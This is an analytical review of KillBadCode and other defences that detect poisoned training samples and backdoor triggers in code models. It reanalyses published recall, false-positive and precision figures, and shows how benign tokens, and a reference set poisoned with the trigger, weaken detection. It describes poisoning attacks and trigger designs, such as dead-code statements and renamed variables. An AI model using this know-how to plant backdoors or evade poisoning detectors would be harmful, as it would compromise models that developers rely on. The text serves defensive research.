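| Clone detection | 21 min | 27 min | 4 h 27 min | 4 h 31 min | 17 h 21 min |
| Code search | 43 min | 55 min | 7 h 42 min | 7 h 44 min | 43 h 18 min |
| Code repair | 5 min | 8 min | 24 h 46 min | 24 h 48 min | 31 h 26 min |

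KillBadCode took four times as long on Devign as on the code-repair dataset, even though Devign has fewer than half as many training samples. This is probably because Devign's functions are longer.

Sun and colleagues report that KillBadCode is 25 times faster than the best baseline on average. Over the four tasks, spectral signatures took 2,251 minutes in total and KillBadCode took 89, which gives the same ratio. The speedup varies widely by task, from 1.8 times on defect detection to 297 times on code repair. Code repair accounts for about two-thirds of the 2,251 minutes.

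Training the backdoored model takes up most of the running time of spectral signatures and activation clustering. On defect detection, training took 33 of the 36 minutes for spectral signatures, so the search for poisoned samples took about 3 minutes, compared with 20 for KillBadCode. On clone detection, the search again took about 3 minutes, compared with 21. KillBadCode's search was faster on the other two tasks, but only slightly on code search, where it took 43 minutes compared with 49. A defender who already had a model trained on the suspect data would therefore save much less time by using KillBadCode, and would save none on defect detection or clone detection.

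## How much clean code is flagged in the authors' tests

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode with each of the five poisoning strategies on each of the four datasets, poisoning 1% of the training samples every time. It flagged all the poisoned samples in all 20 tests. The share of clean samples it flagged varied a lot:

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair | Average |
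|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (fixed) | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% | 1.99% |
| BadCode (mixed) | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 5.00% |
| BNC (fixed) | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% | 2.63% |
| BNC (grammar) | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% | 8.66% |
| CodePoisoner (variable) | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% | 15.77% |
| Average | 10.07% | 9.06% | 6.12% | 1.99% | 6.81% |

The averages here are calculated from the 20 entries, and some differ from the published ones. The paper's abstract gives an overall false-positive rate of 8.30%, but the entries average 6.81%, so the published figure makes KillBadCode look worse than it was. The abstract that Sun and colleagues supplied for the ICSE programme also gives 8.30%, and Yuan and colleagues repeat it in the DetBadCode paper, so it isn't a slip in one draft. Leaving out code repair raises the average to 8.42%, which is close to the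 published figure but doesn't match it.

Sun and colleagues also mistakenly write that the highest false-positive rate was "only 10.07%", which makes the method look better. That figure is the average for defect detection, and six of the 20 tests had a higher rate.

The lowest rate, 0.53% for fixed BadCode on code repair, may be a misprint. A separate table of repeated code-repair tests lists it as 1.53%, while the other four rates match the main table. Using 1.53% would raise the overall average only to 6.86%.

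### Which triggers cause the high rates

The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that contain at least one of the ten listed tokens. Fixed BadCode uses a single trigger token, so at least nine of the ten must be benign. On every dataset, fewer than 4% of clean samples contain any of those ten tokens.

The five Devign tests use the same clean code and differ only in what the attacker did to about 1% of the functions, so the totals for benign tokens should hardly change between tests. When the false-positive rate rises from 3.81% to 23.43%, the extra false positives probably come from tokens that the new trigger added to the list.

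CodePoisoner's `ret_Val_` is a good candidate for this. A tokenizer that splits code finely would break it into pieces like `ret` and `Val`, and C programmers often call a return value `ret`. The attacker also renames every use of the variable, so each piece receives a gain several times per function. KillBadCode could then correctly list `ret` as part of the trigger and discard thousands of clean functions that contain it.

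Grammar-based dead code probably has a similar effect. Each poisoned sample has a different statement, so a list of ten tokens can catch all of them only if it includes tokens that many of the statements share, such as `print` and `exception`. Ordinary programs use these tokens too. For Mixed BadCode, five tokens on the list are short fragments such as `il` and `ite`, which may also be pieces of longer names in clean code.

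This explanation can't be confirmed without the lists of ten tokens, but it fits the order of the attacks, in which the two fixed triggers rank lowest and the renamed variable ranks highest. DetBadCode's added filters lower most of the high rates, some only slightly.

Code repair has low rates for nearly every attack. The running times suggest that its functions are shorter, which probably explains the low rates, since shorter functions are less likely to contain a listed token.

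### How the older defences did

Here are the averages over the same 20 tests:

| Defence | Recall | False-positive rate | Lowest and highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode | 100% | 6.81% | 100% in every test |
| Activation clustering | 30.47% | 29.53% | 0% and 99.84% |
| Spectral signatures | 8.92% | 7.07% | 0% and 48.03% |
| ONION | 31.54% | 71.30% | 7.05% and 49.09% |

On average, activation clustering and spectral signatures flagged poisoned samples barely more often than clean ones, so they did little better than picking samples at random. Activation clustering's results also varied widely between datasets. It caught 98.61% of the samples poisoned with fixed BadCode in the code-repair data but none in the clone-detection data.

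More strangely, ONION flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones in all 20 tests. Its threshold of 0 explains why it flagged so many clean samples, but not why it flagged poisoned ones less often. A poisoned function still contains nearly all its original tokens, so if `static` was enough to flag the clean version, it should usually be enough to flag the poisoned version too. One possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues counted a poisoned sample as caught only when ONION picked out the trigger itself. ONION's recall would then have been measured by a stricter standard than KillBadCode's.

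A better configuration may also have improved the results for spectral signatures. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 configurations of the method against nine attacks on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. At least one other configuration did better than the commonly used one against six of the nine attacks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, configurations that used at least ten directions of variation cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 10.8%.

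That is far better than one would expect from a recall of 8.92%, though the task was different. But every configuration removed 10% or 15% of the training data, so at a poisoning rate of 1% each had to discard at least 9% of the clean samples. KillBadCode discarded less than that in 14 of its 20 tests.

The KillBadCode abstract mentions a fourth baseline, CodeDetector, which Li and colleagues designed to find tokens that sharply lower a backdoored model's performance. Its code isn't public, so Sun and colleagues wrote their own version. That version performed badly, Li's team didn't answer a request for help, and Sun's team left the results out of the paper. Yuan and colleagues later reported that CodeDetector's recall was close to 0% in all their tests. Their figures for it look unreliable, because the false-positive rates they give for CodeDetector on code search range from 1.11% to 20.31%,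 exactly the same range as KillBadCode's on that task.

### Precision at a poisoning rate of 1%

The paper also reports precision for every test, mostly above 95%. These figures can't be right for a corpus in which 1% of the samples are poisoned.

Devign has 21,854 training samples, of which about 219 (1%) are poisoned and 21,635 are clean. Against fixed BadCode, KillBadCode flagged all 219 poisoned samples and 3.81% of the clean ones, or about 824. Precision is therefore 219 out of 1,043, or 21%, but the published figure is 96.42%.

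| Test | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision | Printed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, BadCode (fixed) | 219 | 824 | 21% | 96.42% |
| Devign, CodePoisoner | 219 | 5,069 | 4% | 77.56% |
| BigCloneBench, BadCode (mixed) | 901 | 10,686 | 8% | 89.29% |
| CodeSearchNet, BadCode (fixed) | 2,518 | 2,767 | 48% | 99.11% |
| CodeSearchNet, CodePoisoner | 2,518 | 50,633 | 5% | 83.36% |
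| Bugs2Fix, BadCode (fixed) | 467 | 245 | 66% | 100% |

In 19 of the 20 tests, KillBadCode discarded more clean samples than poisoned ones. The exception is the last row of this table, where the false-positive rate may be a misprint. The precision printed in that row is certainly wrong, because any false positive brings precision below 100%. At the average false-positive rate of 6.81%, KillBadCode discards nearly seven clean samples for each poisoned one.

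The printed precision values are consistent with about half the samples in the calculation being poisoned. If a detector catches every poisoned sample in an even mix of clean and poisoned code, its precision is 1 / (1 + F), where F is the false-positive rate. For mixed BadCode on Devign, F is 5.18%, so the formula gives 95.08%, which matches the printed figure. The formula comes within 0.3 percentage points of the printed precision in 16 of the 20 tests.

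So Sun and colleagues probably calculated precision on equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, or from recall and the false-positive rate as if the numbers were equal. They define both rates but not precision, and they don't say how they calculated it. Yuan and colleagues reprint the same values without an explanation.

KillBadCode probably didn't search for triggers in a corpus that was half poisoned. When Sun and colleagues poisoned half of the code-repair data with fixed BadCode, the false-positive rate was 6.25%, well above the 0.53% in the main results or the 1.53% in the repeated tests. A half-poisoned corpus would be more worrying because the trigger's total would be about fifty times larger than at 1%, and perfect recall would be much less impressive.

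Balanced samples are a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a defender who expected 96% precision on a real corpus would be badly misled.

### Other poisoning rates, corpus sizes and reference sets

The 6.25% comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. Recall was 100% throughout. The last column of this table applies the precision formula to their results:

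| Poisoning rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% | 45% |
| 2% | 1.53% | 57% |
| 3% | 1.63% | 65% |
| 5% | 1.80% | 75% |
| 10% | 2.35% | 83% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 94% |

Precision rises with the poisoning rate even though the false-positive rate also rises. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 7% if recall and the false-positive rate were the same as at a poisoning rate of 1%.

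Real attacks could well be in that lower range. Wang and colleagues found that poisoning 20 samples among 300,000 gave an attack success rate above 80%. In their tests at such low poisoning rates, spectral signatures didn't remove any of the poisoned samples.

Their results also depend on how the developer trains the model. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, a fixed trigger worked on more than 30% of inputs when CodeT5, another code model, trained on one example at a time, but never when it trained on larger batches. Most of their experiments used 10,000 training samples, so 0.05% was probably five poisoned samples. A lower rate can be more dangerous in a larger corpus because it can still mean more poisoned samples.

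The authors' corpus of 454,451 samples includes 20 poisoned ones. At its average false-positive rate, KillBadCode would discard more than 1,500 clean functions from this corpus for each poisoned sample.

KillBadCode might not catch any of 20 poisoned samples in a corpus of 454,451. Such samples would be about 227 times rarer than at a poisoning rate of 1%, so the trigger's total would be about 227 times smaller while the benign tokens' totals stayed the same. Sun and colleagues found perfect recall even on 1,000 code-repair samples, of which about 10 were poisoned if the rate was their usual 1%, but benign tokens also collect smaller totals in a small corpus.

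The size of the reference set mattered more than the size of the corpus. In the code-repair tests, recall rose and the false-positive rate fell as Sun and colleagues added clean snippets, up to about 2,000. Choosing different snippets at random made little difference, with the largest change being from 3.77% to 4.21%, for CodePoisoner. But they repeated only the code-repair tests, where the rates were already low, so it's unclear how stable the 23.43% on Devign is.

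They also tried a reference set from a different source than the suspect code, using another collection of Java functions to search BigCloneBench. Recall stayed at 100%, and the false-positive rate went from 2.50% to 3.81%. (The paper describes this as a test with mixed BadCode, but 2.50% is the main table's figure for fixed BadCode.)

A poisoned reference set is much worse. When Yuan and colleagues put the trigger into 0.5% of the reference snippets (ten in a set of 2,000), recall fell from 100% to 0.11%. Once the n-gram model has counted the trigger as normal code, deleting it no longer helps enough to put it on the list of suspicious tokens. A clean reference set is therefore one of the method's most important assumptions.

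### What discarding clean code does to the model

Sun and colleagues accept that KillBadCode deletes too much, and they note that other defences applied before training have the same problem. Their reply is that the deletions cost little. They trained CodeBERT on clean data, on the poisoned data, and on the poisoned data after filtering it with KillBadCode. The scores below are averages over the five attacks:

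| Task and measure | Clean data | Poisoned data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, accuracy | 63.50% | 61.90% | 61.65% |
| Defect detection, attack success | 30.82% | 99.24% | 33.53% |
| Clone detection, F1 | 98.71% | 98.20% | 97.93% |
| Clone detection, attack success | 1.61% | 100% | 4.00% |
| Code search, ranking quality | 81.46 | 80.22 | 80.06 |
| Code search, average normalised rank | 47.22 | 5.03 | 55.34 |
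| Code repair, similarity to the correct fix | 78.42 | 77.63 | 77.36 |
| Code repair, attack success | 0% | 100% | 3.82% |

(Ranking quality is the mean reciprocal rank, which is high when the right snippet comes near the top. Similarity to the correct fix is the BLEU score, which counts overlapping sequences of tokens.)

Filtering largely disables the backdoors on all four tasks. In defect detection, it lowers the attack success rate to near that of a model that never had a backdoor, and accuracy falls by only a quarter of a percentage point.

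That comparison slightly understates the loss because it uses the backdoored model as the baseline. Filtering is supposed to leave only clean data, so the model trained on clean data is a better baseline, and the loss relative to it is 1.85 points. On all four tasks, the filtered model scores lowest of the three on ordinary inputs, though never by much.

It isn't clear that the missing clean code causes the loss in defect detection. Accuracy dropped most, by 3.5 points, in the test with mixed BadCode, where KillBadCode discarded about 5% of the clean functions. With grammar-based dead code, it discarded nearly 15%, but accuracy dropped by only 0.38 points. The test set has 2,732 functions, so chance alone can easily move a single model's accuracy by a point.

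One of the code-repair results is hard to reconcile with perfect recall. After KillBadCode filtered the training data poisoned with mixed BadCode, the model still produced the attacker's shutdown program for 15.18% of inputs with a trigger. A model that had never seen that program would almost never write it by chance, and the model trained on clean data never did. Some poisoned samples probably survived the filtering, unless there was a mistake in training or measuring the model.

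Sun and colleagues also trained StarCoder-1B, a larger code model, on the Devign data. Filtering reduced the attack success rate from 98.14% to 57.36%, and the filtered model's accuracy was 61.26%. A model trained on clean data had an attack success rate of 57.79% and an accuracy of 61.97%. The filter works on this model too, but the attack is counted as successful on more than half the inputs even when the model has no backdoor.

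An average over the whole test set can also hide a large loss on a small part of it. KillBadCode discards every sample that contains a listed token, including clean ones, so the model never sees those tokens in training. If `rb` is on the list for a Python corpus, and the tokenizer treats it the same way everywhere, the model won't train on any function that opens a file in `rb` mode.

Suppose the listed tokens occur in 3.81% of the test functions, as they do in clean Devign code with fixed BadCode. If accuracy on those functions fell from 62% to 50%, no better than guessing between two labels, overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point, too little to notice in the table above. Reporting accuracy separately for test functions that contain a listed token would reveal such a drop, but Sun and colleagues report only overall scores.

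### Whether detection scores predict attack success

Researchers have to train a new model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter has stopped an attack. This takes a lot of compute, so most choose between configurations by recall instead. Le and colleagues checked whether this works for spectral signatures. They trained a model for each of the 252 combinations of their 28 configurations and the nine attacks, then measured how well three detection scores predicted the attack success rate after filtering.

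They measured how well each score predicts the defence's success using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score puts the results in exactly the right order and near 0 if it is unrelated to them. Recall had a correlation of 0.311, and what they call the false-positive rate had a correlation of 0.169. They define that rate as the share of flagged samples that are clean, or 1 minus precision, so it differs from the false-positive rate in the KillBadCode tests. The best predictor was the share of the remaining samples that are clean, with a correlation of 0.761.

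There is a good reason for the last score to do better. If p is the poisoning rate, R the recall and q the share of the corpus that the filter removes, then

share of remaining samples that are clean = 1 − p(1 − R) / (1 − q).

A recall of 90% leaves about 22 poisoned samples in Devign when the poisoning rate is 1%, but about 219 when it is 10%. Recall therefore doesn't measure how many poisoned samples remain.

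This also means that much of the 0.761 may come from mixing different poisoning rates. Heavier poisoning lowers the share of remaining samples that are clean, and in these experiments it also made the attacks harder to stop. Among attacks with a 1% poisoning rate, Le and colleagues found that recall did almost as well as the new score (a correlation of 0.863 versus 0.871).

At 5%, however, they report −0.045 for recall and 0.569 for the new score. This is surprising because, at a fixed poisoning rate, the new score depends almost entirely on recall. The only other variable is whether the filter removed 10% or 15% of the data, which changes the last term of the formula by about 6%. That could reorder configurations with very similar recall, but it seems too small to explain such a large gap.

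The result for KillBadCode supports part of the authors' reply. If recall really is 100%, the remaining data is entirely clean whether the filter discarded 0.53% or 23.43% of the clean samples, so false positives don't help the attacker. For the same reason, the new score can't measure how much useful code the defender has lost.

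## Why a flagged token need not be a trigger

The results so far count samples, so they don't show which of the ten listed tokens the attacker planted. In many of the tests, most of the ten were not part of the attack. Sun and colleagues still call all ten "trigger tokens" in their description of the algorithm, and a developer reading the list would naturally assume that each one was part of the attack.

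### Three claims about a token

Calling a token suspicious can mean that it is unusual, that the samples containing it are poisoned, or that it makes the trained model give the attacker's output. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Measured in the KillBadCode tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The token is unusual | Its deletion scores under a model of clean code | Yes, for every token |
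| Samples containing it are poisoned | The share of those samples that the attacker altered | Only for the ten tokens together |
| It causes the hidden behaviour | The trained model's outputs with and without it | Not for the listed tokens |

Recall of 100% shows little by itself, because a list that included the opening bracket would flag nearly every function in any corpus. Recall of 100% with a low false-positive rate, such as the 3.81% for fixed BadCode on Devign, shows that at least one listed token is closely associated with the poisoning.

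These figures don't support the second claim for the other nine tokens. If a benign token occurs in 200 of Devign's 21,635 clean functions, it should occur in about two of the 219 poisoned ones. About 1% of the functions containing it are then poisoned, the same share as in the whole corpus, so its presence is no evidence of poisoning.

A token can also be more common in poisoned samples without being part of the trigger. BadCode's attack on code search poisons code whose description contains the target word, such as "file". That code probably contains `filename` more often than other code does. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found `filename` in 9,218 of CodeSearchNet's Python functions. Comparing token counts in poisoned and clean samples would link `filename` to the attack even though the attacker never added it.

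A trigger can also go unflagged. Li and colleagues show a poisoned code-repair sample in which the attacker renamed a function to `ParseFunction` as the trigger. Deleting that name makes the code less predictable, so ONION treats it as an ordinary word.

### Ten tokens from any corpus

KillBadCode lists ten tokens, however weak the evidence against them. With fixed BadCode, the attacker plants one trigger token, so at most 10% of the list can be trigger tokens. With mixed BadCode, which has five, the limit is 50%. Sun and colleagues also tried other values of k, the number of tokens listed, but the list would still include benign tokens. For a single trigger token, the limit is 20% at k = 5 and 4% at k = 25. Neither the KillBadCode paper nor the DetBadCode paper reports what share of the listed tokens were trigger tokens in any test.

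KillBadCode would also list ten suspected triggers for an unpoisoned corpus, and every sample it then discarded would be clean. The Devign results allow a rough estimate of how many samples that would be. Removing the 219 planted copies of `rb` should hardly change the totals for benign tokens, so the new list would contain the same nine benign tokens and one more. KillBadCode would probably flag about 4% of the corpus, or more than 800 functions.

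Sun and colleagues didn't run this test. The lowest poisoning rate they tried for a suspect corpus was 1%. (The DetBadCode paper has a table with a column for 0%, but that is the poisoning rate of the reference set.)

In the closest published experiment, Chen and colleagues applied KillBadCode to clean training data while studying backdoors that arise without an attacker. They report the resulting models' performance, but not which tokens KillBadCode listed or how many samples it discarded. CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection was 61.3% without filtering and 64.6% with it. CodeT5's was 60.4% without filtering and 65.5% with it, while UniXcoder's was 0.7 points lower with filtering. Discarding clean functions is unlikely to improve a model by three to five points, so much of the difference is probably variation between training runs. The results give no sign that filtering did serious harm.

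Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of the DetBadCode paper that "there might be clean tokens among the identified trigger tokens". In describing the new method, they call the ten tokens "candidate trigger tokens", and they add filters to remove benign ones. For fixed BadCode, the identified tokens do include clean ones.

### A case where the trigger stands out

The scores can be much more informative than the list. Sun and colleagues published these average scores for the ten highest-scoring tokens under the n-gram model:

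| Token | Average score |
|---|---|
| `rb` | 0.0490 |
| `L` | 0.0039 |
| `Float` | 0.0029 |
| `Time` | 0.0023 |
| `Int` | 0.0017 |
| `Buffer` | 0.0017 |
| `getInstance` | 0.0015 |
| `Selection` | 0.0013 |
| `name` | 0.0012 |
| `write` | 0.0012 |

The score for `rb` is nearly three times the other nine scores combined. A person reading this table would suspect `rb` and probably ignore the rest. But if both `rb` and `write` were on its list, KillBadCode would treat them the same and discard every function that contained either.

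These figures are averages, while KillBadCode ranks tokens by their totals, and Sun and colleagues don't say what they averaged over. If they averaged over every snippet in the corpus, the totals have the same ratios as the averages. If they averaged over only the places where each token occurs, a common token's total could match the trigger's despite its lower average. Suppose the attacker planted `rb` once in each of 901 of BigCloneBench's 90,102 samples, or 1%. Its total would be about 44, and `name` would reach the same total with about 37,000 occurrences, which is plausible for such a common word in a corpus of that size.

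These ten tokens are probably not the list used to produce the published false-positive rates. They seem to come from Java code, where `name` and `write` are common. Discarding every function that contained either would probably remove a larger share of clean samples than KillBadCode flagged, which was 2.50% in BigCloneBench and 0.53% in Bugs2Fix.

### How benign tokens get high totals

A reference set of 2,000 functions will lack many ordinary words. Chen and colleagues counted how many of Devign's 27,318 functions contain certain words, and found `TYPE` in 2,867, `word` in 312, and `Operation` in only seven. A random sample of 2,000 functions would have about a 59% chance of not including `Operation`. An n-gram model trained on a sample without `Operation` would have no more evidence for it than for a planted `rb`.

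A benign token gets a high total when it is rare in the reference set but common in the suspect corpus, which is most likely when the two come from different sources. Being rare in the reference set isn't enough to put a token on the list. Even with a gain of 0.5 in each of seven functions, `Operation` would have a total of only 3.5.

Project-specific names, for example, can rank above a trigger. Suppose one project supplies 1,500 functions to the suspect corpus, all using a prefix that doesn't appear in the reference set. If deleting the prefix gives an average gain of 0.05 per function, its total is 75. In the earlier invented example, the trigger `rb` had a gain of 0.2 in each of 219 poisoned samples, for a total of 43.8. The prefix ranks higher because it occurs in nearly seven times as many functions, even though the trigger's gain per function is four times as large.

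With that gain, the prefix would outrank the trigger once it occurred in 877 functions. KillBadCode would then discard every function from the project that used the prefix. One such prefix wouldn't push the trigger off the ten-token list, but ten would, and a large project could easily have ten such conventions.

The published Devign tests probably understate this problem. Devign's functions come from just two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. The reference snippets came from CodeXGLUE, which includes Devign, so the model's counts probably included many of the names common in those two projects.

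Word fragments can get high scores even when they come from normal names. Tokens such as `Float`, `Time` and `Int` often appear in the middle of Java names, and deleting one can leave a more common name, as when `getTimeBuffer` becomes `getBuffer`. `Time` then gets a positive score for the same reason that `rb` does in `get_credential_rb`, even though a programmer added `Time` to make the name more specific.

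A fragment also combines gains from the different names that contain it. If the tokenizer splits `Int` out of `getIntBuffer`, `readIntArray` and `parseIntList` as a separate token, all three names contribute to that token's total, even if each name is too rare to matter by itself.

Finally, ignoring negative scores can put a very common token on the list. Suppose a token occurs 10,000 times, and deleting it gives a score of +0.02 in 3,000 places and −0.02 in the other 7,000. Its scores add up to −80, but KillBadCode counts only the positive ones and gives it a total of 60, which is higher than the trigger's 43.8.

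### Trigger tokens that can't activate the backdoor

Even a token that the attacker did plant may not cause the hidden behaviour. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with a CodeBERT clone detector into which they had trained a backdoor. The trigger was a line of Java dead code, `if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")`. They added either the whole statement or one of its 14 tokens to the clean test data and measured the model's F1 score:

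| Added to the test data | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.22% |
| `0.52` | 98.36% |
| `throw` | 98.27% |
| `if` | 97.91% |
| `Exception` | 97.51% |
| `)` | 97.51% |
| `Math` | 97.43% |
| `sin` | 97.19% |
| The whole statement | 0.00% |

The attacker's target label was "non-clone", so an F1 score of zero means the model no longer recognised any real clones. The whole statement therefore worked perfectly as a trigger. No single token lowered the score by more than 1.03 percentage points, and three raised it slightly. A closing bracket lowered it as much as `Exception` did, which suggests that these small changes come from disturbing the code rather than from the backdoor.

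A token such as `sin` can therefore be a good marker of poisoned samples without being able to activate the backdoor alone. If KillBadCode lists `sin` and discards the samples that contain it, the defence works. The list would be much less useful for protecting a model that was already backdoored. Blocking every input that contained `sin` would reject many harmless programs, and it wouldn't stop a grammar-based trigger that used `exp` instead.

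The experiment doesn't show how much of the statement is needed to activate the backdoor. Fourteen tokens make 91 pairs, and Sun and colleagues report no results for pairs or longer fragments. Perhaps `Math.sin` followed by `throw` would be enough.

### CodeDetector: testing tokens on a model

To find out whether a token causes the hidden behaviour, a defender can insert it into clean inputs and see what the model does. CodeDetector, the defence by Li and colleagues, builds on this idea:

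1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input influences a model's output, to score the tokens in each sample. Scale the scores and keep the tokens above 0.5.
3. Insert each of those tokens into all the test samples and measure the model's performance again.
4. If performance falls from p to pᵢ and (p − pᵢ) / p is at least 0.3, treat the token as a trigger and discard every training sample that contains it.
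5. If no token passes this threshold, treat the dataset as clean.

Unlike KillBadCode, CodeDetector can return an empty list. Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.3, which gave the detector its highest F1 score.

With 2% of the data poisoned, CodeDetector had 100% recall and 99.5% precision against a single inserted word. Against dead code, recall was still 100%, but precision fell to 73.5%. The CodeDetector paper explains that the method finds only parts of a longer trigger. From `int testo_init = 0`, it picks out `testo` and `init`, and clean programs use `init` too. So a token can pass a test on the model and still be a poor marker of poisoned samples. Triggers written by a language model were even harder to detect, with 40.8% recall and 37.7% precision.

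CodeDetector can miss a trigger completely, as it would in the clone detector. Adding `sin` lowered the clone detector's F1 score by about 1%, far less than the 30% drop that CodeDetector requires to flag a token. No other token in the trigger statement lowered the score more, so CodeDetector would flag none of them.

This may also explain why Li and colleagues had better results with dead code. Their dead-code statements contain a distinctive name such as `testo_init`, and a model could learn to recognise that name alone, whereas the statement in the clone-detection test is made of ordinary parts. But it doesn't explain the nearly zero recall that Yuan and colleagues report for their own version of CodeDetector. That version also missed samples poisoned with the single token `rb`, although their paper says CodeDetector can detect single-token triggers.

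Part of the problem could be that CodeDetector measures overall performance. Suppose half the test functions in a defect-detection dataset are non-defective and the model's accuracy is 62%. A trigger that made it answer "non-defective" every time would lower its accuracy to 50%, a relative fall of 19%. That is too small a fall for CodeDetector to catch, even though the trigger worked on every input.

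### A test that could settle a case

A defender could avoid this problem by inserting a flagged token into clean inputs that the model doesn't already assign to the attacker's target, then counting how many outputs change to the target. A defender who doesn't know the target could check whether any output becomes much more common. The token should go where the detector found it, for example at the end of a function name, because a model may respond to it only there.

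Any odd insertion can change some outputs, so the defender could also run the same test with other rare tokens for comparison. If `rb` switched 95% of outputs to the target and the other tokens switched 5%, `rb` almost certainly activated the behaviour. Testing ten tokens on Devign's 2,732 test functions takes at most 27,320 predictions, which is little computation compared with training the model. However, the defender has to train on the suspect data first, which KillBadCode is designed to avoid.

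A negative result would be less conclusive because the token might be part of a longer trigger. The defender could also insert the surrounding code, check whether this changes the outputs, and then remove the tokens one at a time.

Chen and colleagues ran a removal test of this kind. They had found that the made-up name `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` moves snippets up the search results of a CodeBERT model trained on clean data. Removing `filename` from the name weakened this effect, raising the average normalised rank from 30.99% to 40.86%. Removing tokens with no strong link to the target word generally made little difference. Yet triggers built from the five tokens most strongly associated with a target worked only slightly better than five random tokens, so a token can matter a great deal within a trigger but have little effect outside it.

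Nobody had poisoned that model, so even a positive result in such a test shows only that the model responds to the token, not that an attacker planted it.

### How the reference set decides what is unusual

A token's deletion score depends on the code used to train the n-gram model, so the same token in the same function can be suspicious with one training set and ordinary with another.

In the code-repair tests, recall and the false-positive rate both improved when Sun and colleagues enlarged the reference set from 200 to 2,000 snippets, probably because both depend on which tokens fill the list's ten places. With too few snippets, ordinary tokens look unusual and enter the list, where they cause false positives and can displace the trigger.

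Larger sets made little difference on the code-repair data, but 2,000 snippets may not be enough for other datasets. That is about 4% of the size of the code-repair training set but less than 1% of CodeSearchNet's. The code-repair data also had the lowest false-positive rates of the four datasets, so it may be the easiest case.

The false-positive rate also depends on the source of the snippets. In the earlier test on BigCloneBench, switching to Java functions from CodeSearchNet raised the rate from 2.50% to 3.81%, which meant about 1,170 more clean samples were flagged. Both datasets contain public Java code, so the change was fairly mild. A company's private code, with its own libraries and naming rules, could differ much more from a public benchmark.

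Sun and colleagues suggest that a defender could also generate the reference snippets with a language model. Generated code may be more uniform than code written by many people, which would make more human habits look unusual. They don't report testing this.

Here are the full results of Yuan and colleagues' test with a poisoned reference set, which used fixed BadCode on code repair:

| Share of reference snippets poisoned | Recall | False-positive rate |
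|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.53% |
| 0.5% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.21% | 0.28% |

How unusual `rb` looks changes from row to row, but in all three it still marks the poisoned samples and should still be able to activate a backdoor.

The collapse is more complete than the earlier `get_credential_rb` example would suggest. If a poisoned reference set raises the probability of `rb` after `credential` from 0.0001 to 0.01, and that of the bracket after `rb` from 0.01 to 0.5, the deletion score for `rb` falls from 5.59 to 1.49, which is still positive. For `rb` to disappear from the list, either the reference set must have made it even more predictable, or benign tokens must have had higher totals.

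The drop in the false-positive rate is also odd. If `rb` leaves the list, the nine benign tokens should stay and flag the same clean functions as before. One possibility is that most of the clean functions flagged in the original test contained `rb` themselves. (The recall of 0.11% is strange as well. One poisoned sample out of 467 is 0.21%, so 0.11% must be an average over several runs or come from a larger number of poisoned samples.)

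A defender therefore can't just draw the reference set from the suspect corpus. If 1% of the corpus is poisoned, a random sample of 2,000 snippets will include about 20 poisoned ones, twice as many as in the test where recall fell to 0.11%. Using code from elsewhere avoids this, but it makes benign names more likely to look unusual.

Yuan and colleagues suggest checking for contamination by splitting the reference set into several parts, training a model on each and comparing the lists of suspected triggers. They don't report trying it. The check needs at least one part without the trigger, because otherwise all the lists could omit it. If a defender randomly splits 2,000 snippets, ten of them poisoned, into five parts, there is a slightly better than even chance that every part will contain a poisoned one. Each part would also have only 400 snippets, well below the 2,000 at which the code-repair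 results stopped improving.

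## Ways to clear benign tokens: labels, program structure and model behaviour

DetBadCode scores tokens in the same way as KillBadCode and takes the same top ten, but it treats them only as candidates. It applies two filters before it discards any samples. A label filter drops candidates that show no link to one particular label, and a removability filter spares functions in which the candidate is a necessary part of the code. (Yuan and colleagues call them token-label distribution analysis and static program analysis.)

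### The label filter

A backdoor in a defect detector links the trigger to one label. The attacker labels every poisoned function "non-defective", so trigger tokens occur far more often under that label than under "defective". A benign token that was flagged only because it is unusual should occur about equally often under both labels.

The filter counts how often each token occurs under each label and takes the log of the ratio, which Yuan and colleagues call the normalised frequency ratio:

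NFR(t) = log( P(t | 0) / P(t | 1) ).

Here 0 means non-defective, 1 means defective, and P(t | 0) is the share of all tokens in non-defective functions that are t. An even split gives zero. The filter also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P ∥ Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) ).

If P and Q are the token distributions under the two labels, each token contributes its NFR multiplied by P(t). A token therefore contributes a lot only if it is both unevenly distributed between the labels and fairly common.

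Finally, the filter keeps a candidate only if its Z-score is at least 3. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between an observed difference and the difference expected by chance. Yuan and colleagues give no formula. For two labels with equal amounts of code, a common one is Z = (a − b) / √(a + b), where a and b are the token's counts under the two labels.

Suppose each label has a million tokens and the attacker has planted `rb` in 219 functions. The other counts are invented:

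| Token | Count, non-defective | Count, defective | NFR | Contribution to divergence | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rb` | 229 | 10 | 3.13 | 0.00072 | 14.2 |
| `hex` | 60 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| `static` | 10,000 | 9,800 | 0.02 | 0.00020 | 1.4 |

Only `rb` passes. `static` contributes more to the divergence than `hex` does, even though it is more evenly split, because it is so common.

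Unlike KillBadCode, DetBadCode can end up with an empty list. On an unpoisoned corpus, ten evenly split candidates would usually all fail the test, so the defender would lose no data. Yuan and colleagues don't report trying this.

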